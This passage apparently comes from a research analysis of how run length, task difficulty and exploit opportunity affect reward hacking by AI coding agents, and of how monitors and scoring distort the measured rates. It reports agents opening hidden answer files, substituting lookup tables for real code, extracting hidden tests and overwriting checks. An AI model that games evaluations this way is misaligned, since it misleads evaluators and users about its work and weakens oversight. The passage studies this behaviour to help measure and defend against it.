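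In SpecBench, the agent does take more actions as the run gets longer. A search program repeatedly prompts it to improve the code, scores each new version on the visible tests and selects the version to continue from. Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap after each round. The typical gap never disappeared, and for two of the three agents, Codex and Claude Code, it started small and increased in the later rounds. It also increased under two of the three search methods, but stayed flatter under the third, which always keeps the best-scoring version found so far.

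In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues reprint an earlier study by the same team on 43 tasks where agents speed up code for graphics processors. The agent could see how fast its code ran in isolation, while the researchers measured whether it also sped up the training of a complete model. The share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds and by 57.8 after 100. If these gaps were cheating rates, b would be about 0.45. A constant hazard would have raised the rate to 95% after 100 rounds.

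The difference does not measure cheating directly. Code that runs faster alone but not inside a larger program may be an honest attempt that fell short, as the incomplete database was. The difference also reflects only the state of the code after each round, so it could fall if the agent later replaced an exploit with honest work.

Even where the code does contain an exploit, the increase does not necessarily mean that the agent became more inclined to cheat. Suppose one version in a hundred contains an exploit, and the exploit beats every honest version on the visible score. After 100 rounds, there is a 63% chance that at least one such version exists, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring version will choose it. In the compiler run described above, the search selected the lookup table in this way, because it scored 97% on the visible tests. An earlier version was a genuine 7,900-line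 compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones.

The team's explanation for the increase is that early rounds use up most of the honest improvements, leaving mainly exploits for later rounds. If so, the honest route gets harder during the run even though the task stays the same, which makes difficulty a mediator. Holding the chance of further honest progress constant would then remove much of the effect.

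### When the first cheat comes and whether it recurs

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* lengthened runs by having agents play ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of the earlier games. A file containing the secret word was hidden in the same file system each time. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 did not cheat in this set-up, so the paper concentrates on GPT-5-codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 20 runs each. These models often played several games before first opening the file, but after cheating once they almost always cheated again.

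The late start counts against the pure per-task model, in which a dishonest run is dishonest from the beginning. *BenchShield* reports a similar pattern within single tasks, where agents did legitimate work first and exploited the environment partway through. But a late first cheat doesn't show that the hazard rate rises. If the hazard were constant at 10% per game, 65% of runs would include a cheat by the tenth game. Of those runs, only 15% would have their first cheat in the first game, and about 37% would have it in the sixth game or later. Evidence of a rising hazard would require more than half of first cheats to fall in the second half of the run, which a constant hazard is not expected to produce. With 20 runs per model, a moderate rise would be hard to detect.

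Differences between runs could explain some of the recurrence. If half of all runs had a 50% chance of cheating in each game and the other half never cheated, the average rate would be 25%. Among runs that had already cheated, the rate in later games would be 50%, even though no cheat affected a later one. The rate after a cheat will be higher than the overall rate whenever runs differ in how likely they are to cheat.

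But heterogeneity can't explain both near-certain recurrence and a late start in the same runs. A run with a fixed 95% chance of cheating in every game would nearly always cheat in the first one, while a run with a fixed 15% chance might well start late but would seldom cheat twice in a row. The chance of cheating must therefore change during the run, which is state dependence.

The obvious change is that the agent has learned where the answer is. Once it has found the file, it can open it with a single command in later games. Gemini's reasoning in one run fits this account. It noted that it had used a decrypted file in the previous game and planned to try the same approach again. In the experiment that hid the answer at six levels, two models read the file in every run when the prompt gave its location, so knowing the location can be enough for a model to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments*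 calls cheating "addictive", which suggests a growing willingness to cheat, but these games cannot distinguish willingness from knowledge. Moving the file before every game would help separate the two, because an agent that had learned only the location would have to search again.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a test of this kind, with a new problem instead of a moved file. Some agents began with a problem whose record of accepted work included a cheat, and others with a problem whose record was empty. All then received a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of the others. The researchers chose which record each agent saw, so fixed differences between agents are unlikely to explain the gap. Knowing where an answer was in the first problem would not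 help with the second, so the agents seem to have carried over something more general, such as a method or the belief that cheating is acceptable.

The effect depended heavily on having the earlier conversation in context. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, compared with the same 32%. With 84 or 168 agents in each group, a seven-point difference could easily be chance. Either the notes left out whatever made the first agent more likely to cheat, or reading about an accepted cheat has less effect than having it in the conversation. In a long run, the number of steps may therefore matter less than how much of its own history the agent still has in context.

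These results appear to conflict with the earlier calculation from *BenchShield*'s counts, which showed fewer repeated cheats than a constant hazard would produce. They probably differ because one successful exploit may provide all the credit available on a single task, leaving the agent no reason to look for another, while each new game or problem in a series gives it a new reason to cheat.

Recurrence does not affect the share of runs that contain a cheat, so it does not affect b, but it has a large effect on the number of cheats. If the hazard of a first cheat is 10% per game and every later game then involves cheating, a ten-game run contains 4.1 dishonest games on average and a twenty-game run contains 12.1. Doubling the length almost triples the number of dishonest games but raises the share of runs with at least one only from 65% to 88%.

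### What the results imply for the exponent

The longest tasks are in Desai and colleagues' benchmark, which had a median of 2,347 steps and attempted exploits in 13.8% of runs. The closest match among shorter tasks is the version of Thaman's benchmark with all four defences, because both teams had tried to remove exploits. Its cheating rate was 0.8%, and an honest solution to a standard task took about 12 tool calls. If the hazard per call implied by those two figures had stayed constant, about 79% of runs on Desai and colleagues' benchmark would have included an attempt. The measured 13.8% corresponds to a b of about 0.55.

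The table lists this comparison with the others that yield a number. The first row covers the seven models that cheated most on Thaman's standard tasks. For these models, exposure alone could explain the increase on the hard versions.

| Comparison | Change in length | Implied b | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and hard tasks | 12 to 23 tool calls | 0.8 to 1.2 | Difficulty and number of decoys |
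| Single tasks and five-task chains | 1 to 5 tasks | 0.4 | Kinds of exploit available, mix of tasks |
| Rounds of code optimization | 10 to 100 rounds | 0.45 | Remaining room for honest gains; measure includes honest failure |
| Defended short tasks and very long tasks | 12 calls to 2,347 steps | 0.55 | Models, tasks, defences and method of detection |

None of these is a clean estimate. The last row compares different models on unrelated tasks, and its b would be about 0.15 if the undefended rate of 6.5% were used. In the first row, the hard versions were more difficult as well as longer, so difficulty may explain some of the increase that the calculation attributes to length. The second row rests on about five dishonest chains. Still, b is clearly below 1 in the three rows that cover at least a fivefold range, which counts against a constant hazard that is the same for every run. It is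 also above 0, which counts against the pure per-task model, although greater difficulty or opportunity on the longer tasks could explain some of the increase.

SpecBench's 27 points per tenfold increase cannot go in the table, because the gap it measures isn't a cheating rate. The reasoning experiments suggest a low b if length is measured in reasoning tokens, but those tokens add few chances to cheat. The ten-game runs would allow the most direct estimate of b, since their logs record when each run first cheated, but 20 runs per model are too few for a precise estimate.

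The higher values of b for the short range may be consistent with the lower ones for the long ranges. In the earlier mixture of leaky and guarded environments, b was about 0.8 between 10 and 100 steps. It falls to 0.4 between 100 and 1,000 steps, because the agent has already cheated in nearly all the leaky environments, and rises back to 0.8 between 1,000 and 10,000 steps as the agent cheats in more of the guarded ones. A value of b measured over one range of lengths can therefore be wrong by a factor of two over the next, even when the hazard in each environment stays constant.

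## How detection and scoring distort the effect of length

Every estimate of b so far uses the recorded cheating rates without correcting for detection errors. A recorded rate counts only the runs that a person or a program flagged as cheating. A longer run has more honest steps that could be mistaken for cheating and more places where a cheat could go unnoticed. False alarms can therefore create an apparent length effect where there is none, and missed cheats can hide a real one.

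### Errors that add up over many steps

A monitor is usually a second language model that reads the log of a run. Suppose it judges each step separately and wrongly flags 0.01% of honest steps. It will then flag 1% of honest 100-step runs and 39% of honest 5,000-step runs. In the general equation, b is then exactly 1, so agents that never cheat would look just like agents with a constant cheating hazard of 0.01% per step.

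Monitors also miss cheats. Let q be the probability of a false alarm at an honest step, r the probability that the monitor flags a step at which the agent cheats (its per-step sensitivity), and m the number of such steps in a dishonest run. If the errors are independent, the monitor catches a dishonest run with probability S = 1 − (1 − r)^m. For runs of n steps with a true per-task rate of P, the observed rate is approximately

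P(observed) = 1 − (1 − q)^n × (1 − S × P)

The first factor is the chance that the monitor raises no false alarm during a run, and the second is the chance that it catches no cheating. The table applies the formula to invented cases.

| True rate at 100 and 5,000 steps | Monitor | Observed, 100 steps | Observed, 5,000 steps | Apparent b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 0% | 0.01% false alarms per step | 1.0% | 39% | 1 |
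| 5% and 5% | No errors | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.01% false alarms per step | 5.9% | 42% | 0.56 |
| 5% and 15% | No errors | 5% | 15% | 0.3 |
| 5% and 15% | Catches 90% of dishonest short runs but 30% of dishonest long ones | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0 |

When agents cheat equally often at both lengths, false alarms alone raise the apparent b from 0 to 0.56. The comparison between Thaman's defended tasks and the very long tasks of Desai and colleagues gave almost the same value. A false-alarm rate of 0.006% per step would produce the 13.8% that Desai and colleagues found, even if no agent had cheated. An audit of runs with thousands of steps therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate per step, though this is no evidence that their audit made such errors.

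The last row shows the opposite problem. A log of several million tokens may be too long for a monitor to read in one piece, and a single command that opens an answer file is easy to overlook. If the monitor misses a larger share of the cheating in long runs, a threefold increase in cheating can disappear from the measured rates.

Repeated cheating within a run also distorts the slope of the observed cheating rate against length. Suppose that 10% of runs are dishonest at every length and the monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each dishonest step. If a dishonest short run contains one such step and a dishonest long run contains four, the monitor catches 50% of the dishonest short runs and 94% of the long ones, so the observed rate rises from 5% to 9.4%. This distortion is likely when a long run is a series of similar tasks, since agents that cheated in one game of Wordle nearly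 always cheated again in later games.

Testing a monitor for use on long runs takes a lot of data. To keep false alarms below 1% of honest 5,000-step runs, the per-step false-alarm rate q must be no higher than 0.0002%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million steps without a false alarm, or 300 full-length runs, all known to be honest.

Human review of the flagged runs reduces false alarms at every length, but longer honest runs are still more likely to be labelled as cheating. If reviewers wrongly uphold one false alarm in twenty, they will label 0.05% of honest 100-step runs and 2% of honest 5,000-step runs as cheating, still a 40-fold difference. Reviewers also can't catch cheating that the monitor missed unless they read the unflagged runs.

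### How METR found cheating in 2025

METR calculated its 2025 cheating rates for o3 using two detection methods, one for each collection of tasks. On RE-Bench, where cheating can produce an implausibly high score, METR looked for such scores and read the runs behind them. In the three groups of tasks where this revealed cheating, staff then read every run and found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced high scores.

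Looking for high scores doesn't detect cheating on HCAST, because no score can exceed 1 and many tasks are pass or fail. For those tasks, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read o3's output and report suspected cheating. Both methods gave many false alarms, so METR used them only to select runs for people to review.

METR compared the two methods on the same RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Both methods found the same two cases of cheating. The monitor alone found two more, and the score check alone found one more.

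The overlap gives a rough idea of how much each method misses. The monitor caught two of the three cases that the score check found, which suggests a sensitivity of 67%, and the score check caught two of the monitor's four, which suggests 50%. If the methods miss cases independently, the estimated total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, which would mean that both missed one case. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Five known cases are far too few for a reliable estimate. Failed, inconspicuous attempts are also probably hard for both methods to find, which would make the true total higher. METR concluded that its counts might be a significant underestimate.

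If the monitor also caught two-thirds of the cheating on HCAST, the true rate there would be about 1% instead of 0.7%, and the 43-fold gap between the collections would shrink to 29-fold. For detection to explain the whole gap, the monitor would have to miss 98% of the HCAST runs that involved cheating. The change in detection method may exaggerate the gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

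Even human readers can't always tell whether an agent cheated. METR set aside one RE-Bench task that permits only a few operations from a programming library. Models often used forbidden operations, and METR could not tell whether they were breaking the rule for a higher score or had forgotten it. An agent is presumably more likely to forget an instruction it read several hours ago, so counting such cases as cheating could make the cheating rate rise with task length for reasons unrelated to exploits.

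When NIST, the US standards agency, considers whether an evaluation is valid, it judges whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model knew that it did. This rule would count breaking a forgotten instruction as cheating, but reviewers could apply it in the same way to short and long runs without having to find a revealing passage in the model's reasoning.

Such passages are often missing. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models frequently cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and that when asked afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore uses a monitor that reads the actions as well as the reasoning and labels both individual actions and whole runs. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how many cases it misses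 by testing it on cheating that people had found by hand.

AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, but the estimate of b may still be too high or too low, depending on the task lengths at which cheating was missed. To tell which, evaluators would need a separate miss rate for each range of lengths, not just an overall one.

### Attempts, successes and denominators

Even with perfect detection, the rule for what counts as cheating can change the slope. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), which studies hacking tasks, counts successful cheating, failed attempts to cheat and probing of the evaluation's infrastructure. It contrasts this with an earlier audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues of 464 successful runs on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In 16 of those runs (3.4%), the agent had searched for published solutions or overwritten tests.

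When an audit covers only successful runs, the cheating rate it reports depends on how often honest work succeeds. Suppose an agent passes by cheating in 2% of runs at every length, and passes honestly in 80% of runs on short tasks and 8% of runs on long ones. Cheating then accounts for 2.4% of successes on short tasks and 20% on long ones, because honest successes are rarer on long tasks, even though the agent is no more likely to cheat on them. To estimate b, an analyst has to divide by all runs.

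Combining several attempts at one task can have a similar effect. In its software category, *CheatBench* counts a task as cheated on if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt. An agent that cheats in 10% of its attempts would have a rate of 10% on tasks with one attempt and 27% on tasks with three. If evaluators gave long tasks more attempts than short ones, this rule would raise the measured cheating rate on long tasks even if length had no effect on the agent's behavior.

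### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating also affects estimates of the length of task a model can complete. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for a task that an agent has a predicted 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent can work alone. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR launches six runs on each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from human completion time. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag possible cheating, and several people then review the flagged runs.

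When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer to one task. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR published three estimates of the model's 50% horizon, which differ only in how they treat runs in which it cheated.

| Runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
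|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs.

Each way of scoring runs with cheating assumes something about how the agent would have done without the exploit. Suppose 100 runs on long tasks include 30 honest successes, 40 honest failures and 30 runs with cheating. Counting the runs with cheating as failures gives a success rate of 30%, which is correct if the agent cheated only where it would have failed. Counting them as successes gives 60%, which is correct if the agent would have passed honestly in all 30. Dropping them gives 30 out of 70, or 43%, which is correct if the agent would have succeeded as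 often in them as in the other runs.

Several of the difficulty experiments suggest that agents cheat more when honest success is unlikely, so dropping the cheating runs would make an agent look more capable than it is. Counting all cheating as failure can make it look less capable, since Cursor's comparison of open and sealed environments suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 often looked up fixes it could have written itself. If both findings hold for GPT-5.6 Sol, the true rate in this example lies between 30% and 43%.

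Dropping the runs with cheating can also remove whole tasks. With six runs per task, a task disappears only if the agent cheats in all six. The chance of that is 2% if it cheats in half of its runs on the task and 53% if it cheats in nine out of ten. The lost tasks are therefore mostly those on which the agent cheats almost every time.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping the runs left METR without data on several informative long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, according to the technology news site The Decoder. At six runs each, those five provide 30 runs, and losing two of the tasks would leave 18. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with this suite, so the estimates of 71 and 270 hours depend heavily on extending a curve beyond most of the data.

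The shortage of long tasks made estimates uncertain even before GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. How cheating was scored mattered less for earlier models, if a second-hand account on gentic.news is right. The account puts GPT-5.4 at 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success, a little over a twofold difference.

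### What the three estimates imply about cheating by length

METR published no cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but one can be roughly estimated from the model's time horizons. If one success curve counts every run with cheating as a failure and another counts it as a success, the gap between them at a given task length is the share of runs with cheating. METR's summary gives only the 50% point of each curve, so the steepness has to come from another model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is about a quarter of its 50% horizon, so its odds of success roughly halve each time task length doubles. The estimates below use that steepness for both curves and 270 hours for the higher horizon.

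| Human time | Success rate, cheating as failure | Success rate, cheating as success | Implied share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% | 99.9% | 2% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 99.6% | 8% |
| 4 hours | 74% | 98.5% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 41% | 94% | 53% |

The third estimate, which drops the runs with cheating, provides a partial check. If the two curves are equally steep, it should give a horizon of about 55 hours, the geometric mean of 11.3 and 270, however steep they are. METR's figure of 71 hours is reasonably close, but its interval is wide enough to include almost any plausible answer.

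The reconstruction suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated mostly on long tasks, which fits METR's loss of data on those tasks. It does not show that length caused the cheating, because the longer tasks are also harder. Part of the increase with length also comes from the calculation itself, since at most 2% of runs can contain cheating on tasks where the agent passes honestly 98% of the time. These percentages are therefore not a sound basis for estimating b.

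### The latest published rates

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports how often models attempted to cheat in AISI's tests of hacking ability, based on 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. The standard error of each rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so the three OpenAI models may not differ. AISI saw no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and thinks training methods explain much of the variation.

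GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate is unremarkable in this group, despite its record rate on METR's standard scaffold. The two evaluators use different tasks and monitors, and METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of task instructions also affect the rate. Comparing one evaluator's rate on short tasks with another's on long tasks would therefore provide only weak evidence about the effect of length.

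Newer models vary even more on *CheatBench*, which plants opportunities to cheat in most of its tasks. The overall cheating rate was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 46% for Claude Fable 5.1, 47% for GPT-6 Astra, 72% for GPT-6 Sol and 78% for Grok 4.7. The kind of task matters as much as the model. GPT-6 Sol cheated on every task in creative writing and knowledge work, but on none in software engineering, where the opportunity to cheat was a known fix in the version history.

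Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions in about 0.25% of coding tasks drawn from OpenAI employees' real use. OpenAI counted actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services or inventing research results. The rate is a fiftieth of AISI's for the same model, but OpenAI counted different actions on ordinary work, so the ratio doesn't measure how much an evaluation encourages cheating. OpenAI advises users to supervise the model's coding work, especially in long runs.

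Neither AISI nor METR has published these models' cheating rates by task length, but METR's suite now has more long tasks on which to measure them. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). With more long tasks, an analyst could drop some runs without losing most of the evidence at that length. But open-ended work often has no automatic score, and evaluators may look for cheating differently there. If they do, detection will again vary with task length wherever the open-ended tasks are also the long ones.

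## Study designs and regressions that separate the three

Every estimate of b, the exponent on length in the general equation, has so far come from a comparison in which something else changed along with length. A purpose-built experiment or a careful regression can isolate length better, but the analyst first has to decide what "the effect of length" should include. For example, a longer run gives the agent more time to come across an answer key, and whether the resulting cheating counts as an effect of length depends on what the analyst wants to know.

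### Total and direct effects

Suppose an agent finds a leaked answer file in 20% of 50-step runs and 60% of 200-step runs. At either length, it cheats in 30% of the runs in which it finds the file and in 2% of the others. The overall cheating rate is then 7.6% for short runs and 18.8% for long ones, and the difference of 11.2 percentage points is the total effect of length. The direct effect of length is zero, because the cheating rate is the same at both lengths among runs in which the agent found the file, and also among runs in which it didn't.

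A regression that leaves out opportunity estimates the total effect of task length on cheating, and adding opportunity to it gives the direct effect. A company that wants to let an agent work four times as long in the same environment needs the total effect, because the agent will use some of the extra time to look around. An evaluator who plans to remove the file needs the direct effect, which shows whether length would still affect cheating without it.

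Exploit opportunity mediates the effect of a longer run on cheating only when the run itself creates the opportunity. As Desai and colleagues point out, the elaborate scoring of very long tasks can expose answer files, build scripts and writable tools, and these opportunities exist before the run starts. They therefore confound comparisons with short tasks that have simpler graders. To estimate the total effect of a longer run, the analyst should control for the opportunities present at the start but not for the files the agent opened during the run.

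Controlling for what the agent found can also create a false effect of length. Suppose that in half of all runs the agent is prone to cheating. It looks for the answer file immediately, always finds it, and cheats 80% of the time. In the other half the agent never cheats, and it comes across the file only if the run is long. The overall cheating rate is 40% for both short and long runs. Among runs in which the agent found the file, the rate is 80% for short runs and 40% for long ones, because only cheating-prone agents find the file in a short run. An analyst who compared only those runs would wrongly conclude that longer runs halve the cheating rate.

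Difficulty also has two parts. The first is how hard each piece of work is, which confounds the effect of length if longer tasks are made of harder pieces, as they may be. The second is the agent's overall chance of success, which falls as the number of pieces grows, even if each piece is easy. If this lower chance leads the agent to cheat, it mediates the effect of length on cheating. Controlling for how hard the work is per hour keeps the mediated effect in the estimate, while controlling for the overall chance of success removes it.

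### Four cells instead of two

Suppose the cheating hazard is 0.1% per step on easy tasks and 0.3% on hard ones, and tasks take either 50 or 200 steps.

| | 50 steps | 200 steps | Increase in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 4.9% | 18.1% | 13 | 3.7 |
| Hard tasks | 13.9% | 45.2% | 31 | 3.2 |

In a benchmark with only short easy tasks and long hard ones, the cheating rate would rise ninefold, from 4.9% to 45.2%, and the cumulative hazard twelvefold, from 0.05 to 0.60. Length contributes a factor of 4 and difficulty a factor of 3, but the two rates would be the same if either one alone accounted for the full twelvefold rise. More runs on the same two kinds of task would not separate the effects of length and difficulty.

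Either missing cell is enough to separate the effects of difficulty and length if those effects multiply. Short hard tasks have three times the cumulative hazard of short easy ones, so difficulty accounts for a factor of 3 and length for the remaining factor of 4. With both missing cells, the analyst can also check whether the effects multiply.

Length and difficulty do not interact in the hazards, meaning that the effect of length does not depend on difficulty. Quadrupling the length quadruples the cumulative hazard in both rows. Other scales do show an interaction, and they disagree about its direction. In percentage points, going from 50 to 200 steps adds 13 on easy tasks and 31 on hard ones, so an analyst might conclude that agents become less honest the longer they work on hard tasks. In ratios, the effect of length is larger on easy tasks, where the rate rises 3.7-fold, than on hard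 ones, where it rises 3.2-fold. Logistic regression would also show a slight interaction, since the odds of cheating rise 4.3-fold on easy tasks and 5.1-fold on hard ones.

Percentage points are still the right scale for deciding where to limit run length, because lengthening a hundred hard tasks adds 31 dishonest runs, while lengthening a hundred easy ones adds 13. Percentage points are not suited to deciding whether the agent behaves differently late in a hard task.

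Detecting an interaction takes much more data than estimating b. With 500 independent runs in each of the four cells, the 95% confidence interval for b would extend about 0.17 either side of the estimate. With the same 2,000 runs, the analyst could estimate the interaction only to within a factor of about 1.7, and so could not rule out that quadrupling the length multiplies the cumulative hazard by 4 on easy tasks and by nearly 7 on hard ones.

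### A factorial experiment

Existing benchmarks contain few short hard tasks or long easy ones, so the surest way to get them is to build them. In a factorial experiment, the researcher makes a version of each task for every combination of length, difficulty and exploit opportunity, then runs the agent on all of them. With two lengths, two levels of difficulty, and an exploit either present or absent, each task has eight versions.

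Changing one factor at a time takes fewer runs but can miss effects that need two factors together. Bouke describes a factorial study, The Missing Boundary, that varied the pressure to reach a goal, the strength of the agent's constraints, and the opportunity for an unsafe action across 1,800 runs. Agents caused effects outside their permitted limits only when their constraints were weakened and they had an opportunity they could act on. An experimenter who started with intact constraints and no opportunity, and changed only one of them, would have seen no such effects. Part of this interaction is true by definition, because an agent can't carry out an action that the environment makes impossible. The more informative result is that opportunity alone, with the constraints intact, produced no such effects.

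No version of a task changes exactly one thing. The table lists the main side effects to watch for.

| Change to the task | Purpose | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Add easy work | More length, same difficulty | Adds files to search and work to fake, and leaves the instructions further back in the agent's context |
| Keep only the hardest part | Less length, same difficulty | The finished parts may contain hints, and the agent has no history of its own with the task |
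| Raise the pass mark | More difficulty, same work to begin with | The agent may work for longer, and an exploit saves it more effort |
| Plant an exploit | More opportunity | The planted files may help with honest work or make the task look like a test |
| Remove an exploit | Less opportunity | The fix may also block a legitimate solution |

**Adding easy work.** Thaman's small tasks, such as validating email addresses or comparing version numbers, could be used as padding to lengthen a main task. Agents cheat on these too. The 2.3% rate for chains of five implies about 9% for chains of twenty if the chance of cheating is the same on each task. The researcher should therefore run the padding alone, the main task alone, and the two together. If agents cheat in 9% of the padding runs and 10% of the main-task runs, the combined rate should be about 18%. A higher rate would mean that one part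 makes the agent more likely to cheat on the other.

The padding can go before or after the main task. Only padding placed before it gives the agent a long history when it reaches the hard part, so comparing the two versions tests the effect of that history without changing the total length. The padding also has to be hard to automate, because renaming ten thousand files adds only one step if the agent can do it with one command.

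**Shortening hard tasks.** Some tasks are already hard for their length. Kwa and colleagues found that tasks in which the agent guesses a hidden function, and is penalized for each probe, were among the hardest in their time range. In another case, adding simple comments to ten Python files took a maintainer of the project five minutes, but three models failed in about thirty attempts. An outside contractor needed an hour and a half, so whether this task counts as short depends on whose time the researcher uses. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may find the task easy, so researchers need to measure the honest success rate again for each agent.

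The Wordle games with few guesses in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* also belong in the short, hard cell.

**Raising the pass mark.** Tasks with continuous scores allow a cleaner change in difficulty. Kwa and colleagues converted RE-Bench scores into passes and failures by using the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark. A researcher could tell the agent to reach a lower or higher score while leaving every file unchanged. If a higher target makes the agent work longer, the extra steps result from difficulty and belong in its total effect.

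A researcher can run the same task with and without an exploit by using the script with which Roth and colleagues planted their folder of solutions and tests. The script works on any task in a common format. The control version should contain a folder with the same name and the same number of files, all useless, so that the agent has equally many files to search in both versions. If the agent opens this folder, the log records an attempt even though there is nothing to gain. Bouke argues that analysts can separate the agent's tendency to try an exploit from the chance that an attempt succeeds in the environment only if they know that chance or fix it by design.

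The planted tests may also make honest work easier. In one of Roth and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 5 reported that the tests had shown it how to handle edge cases it would otherwise have had to guess. Planting the tests changes difficulty as well as opportunity, unless the task description already specifies those cases.

All versions should use the same underlying data. Thaman's software generates each task from a seed, a number that determines its contents, so two conditions can share the same inputs and most differences between tasks cancel out. If each condition used different tasks, the number of tasks would matter more than the number of runs. With a correlation of 0.2 between runs on the same task, 500 runs spread over ten tasks carry about as much information as 46 independent runs. Researchers should also treat the step limit the same way in every version because, as Bouke notes,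 an agent that knows its budget may behave differently as the budget runs out.

Thaman's benchmark already has settings for difficulty, chain length and each of its four defences, but he reports their effects separately. Varying these settings together would show whether the defences also prevent the additional cheating on hard versions. If the defences removed the same proportion of the cumulative hazard from easy and hard versions, the effects of opportunity and difficulty would multiply. A smaller proportional reduction on hard versions would suggest that an agent under pressure searches for exploits that the defences missed.

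### A regression for existing data

When researchers can't create new versions, they can extend the general equation to data on many tasks and agents. For agent j on task i,

log(−log(1 − P)) = a_j + b log n_i + c D_ij + d O_i + u_i

Here P is the chance that agent j cheats in a run on task i, n is the length of an honest solution, D is the difficulty of the task for that agent, and O measures the exploits present at the start. The agent effect a_j accounts for some agents cheating more than others on every task. The task effect u_i accounts for anything unmeasured that makes all agents more likely to cheat on a task.

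The results of Desai and colleagues show why the regression needs the task effect u_i. Agents attempted exploits on 15 of the 20 audited tasks and never on the other five. If the 1,300 runs were spread evenly, each task had 65. If every task had the average attempt rate of 13.8%, the chance of no attempts on a given task would be about 1 in 15,000, so the rates clearly differ between tasks. Without u_i, the regression would treat 65 runs on one unusual task as 65 independent pieces of evidence about length, and its confidence intervals would be far too narrow.

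Task effects can be fixed or random. Fixed effects give every task its own intercept, so the analyst can't estimate b, because length doesn't vary within a task. Random effects treat the intercepts as draws from a common distribution, which lets the analyst estimate b but requires assuming that the intercepts are unrelated to length. If long tasks tend to have exploits that nobody has recorded, the estimate of b will include the effect of those exploits. Padded versions avoid the problem because the same task then appears at two lengths.

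A task that is hard for one agent may be easy for another, so comparing models on the same task varies difficulty while keeping the exploits the same. In such a comparison, Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and held-out test results shrinks as models score higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But more capable models also differ in training, and if each model has only one overall capability score, a regression can't separate the effect of that score from the agent effects.

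A regression of this kind is needed to test the claim that interacting parts matter more than the difficulty of writing the code, because code size alone doesn't measure difficulty. Including the rate at which other agents solve each task in the regression would test the claim directly.

If logs record when the first cheat occurred, the analyst can instead use the step-by-step regression from *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. It has a separate intercept for every step, so the baseline hazard can rise or fall in any pattern. For runs with thousands of steps, one intercept per block of steps would be more practical. The regression can also include predictors that change during the run, such as the number of tests failed so far. But longer runs accumulate more failures, so this count is partly a mediator, and including it removes some of the total effect of length.

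#### Correlated predictors

Even a correctly specified regression needs some long tasks that are easy and some short tasks that are hard. If two predictors have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimate is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 5.3 times as large, so the confidence intervals are 2.3 times as wide and the analyst needs about five times as many tasks for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.95, the variance is about 10 times as large.

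A correlation of 0.9 between length and difficulty is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explains roughly 80% of the variation in average success rates, which corresponds to a correlation of about that size. Their tasks range from seconds to many hours, so the correlation should be lower among tasks with a narrower range of lengths. Dropping difficulty from the regression would narrow the interval for b, but the estimate would then mix any effect of difficulty with the effect of length.

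Errors in the measure of difficulty cause a worse problem, because collecting more data doesn't reduce it. Suppose that length has no effect, that its correlation with true difficulty is 0.9, and that 20% of the variation in measured difficulty is noise. A linear regression with standardized predictors would then give coefficients of 0.51 for length and 0.48 for difficulty, when they should be 0 and 1. Length gets a large coefficient because it tracks true difficulty about as well as the noisy measure does. An effect of length that remains "after controlling for difficulty" may therefore be due only to a poor measure of difficulty.

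### Measures of difficulty

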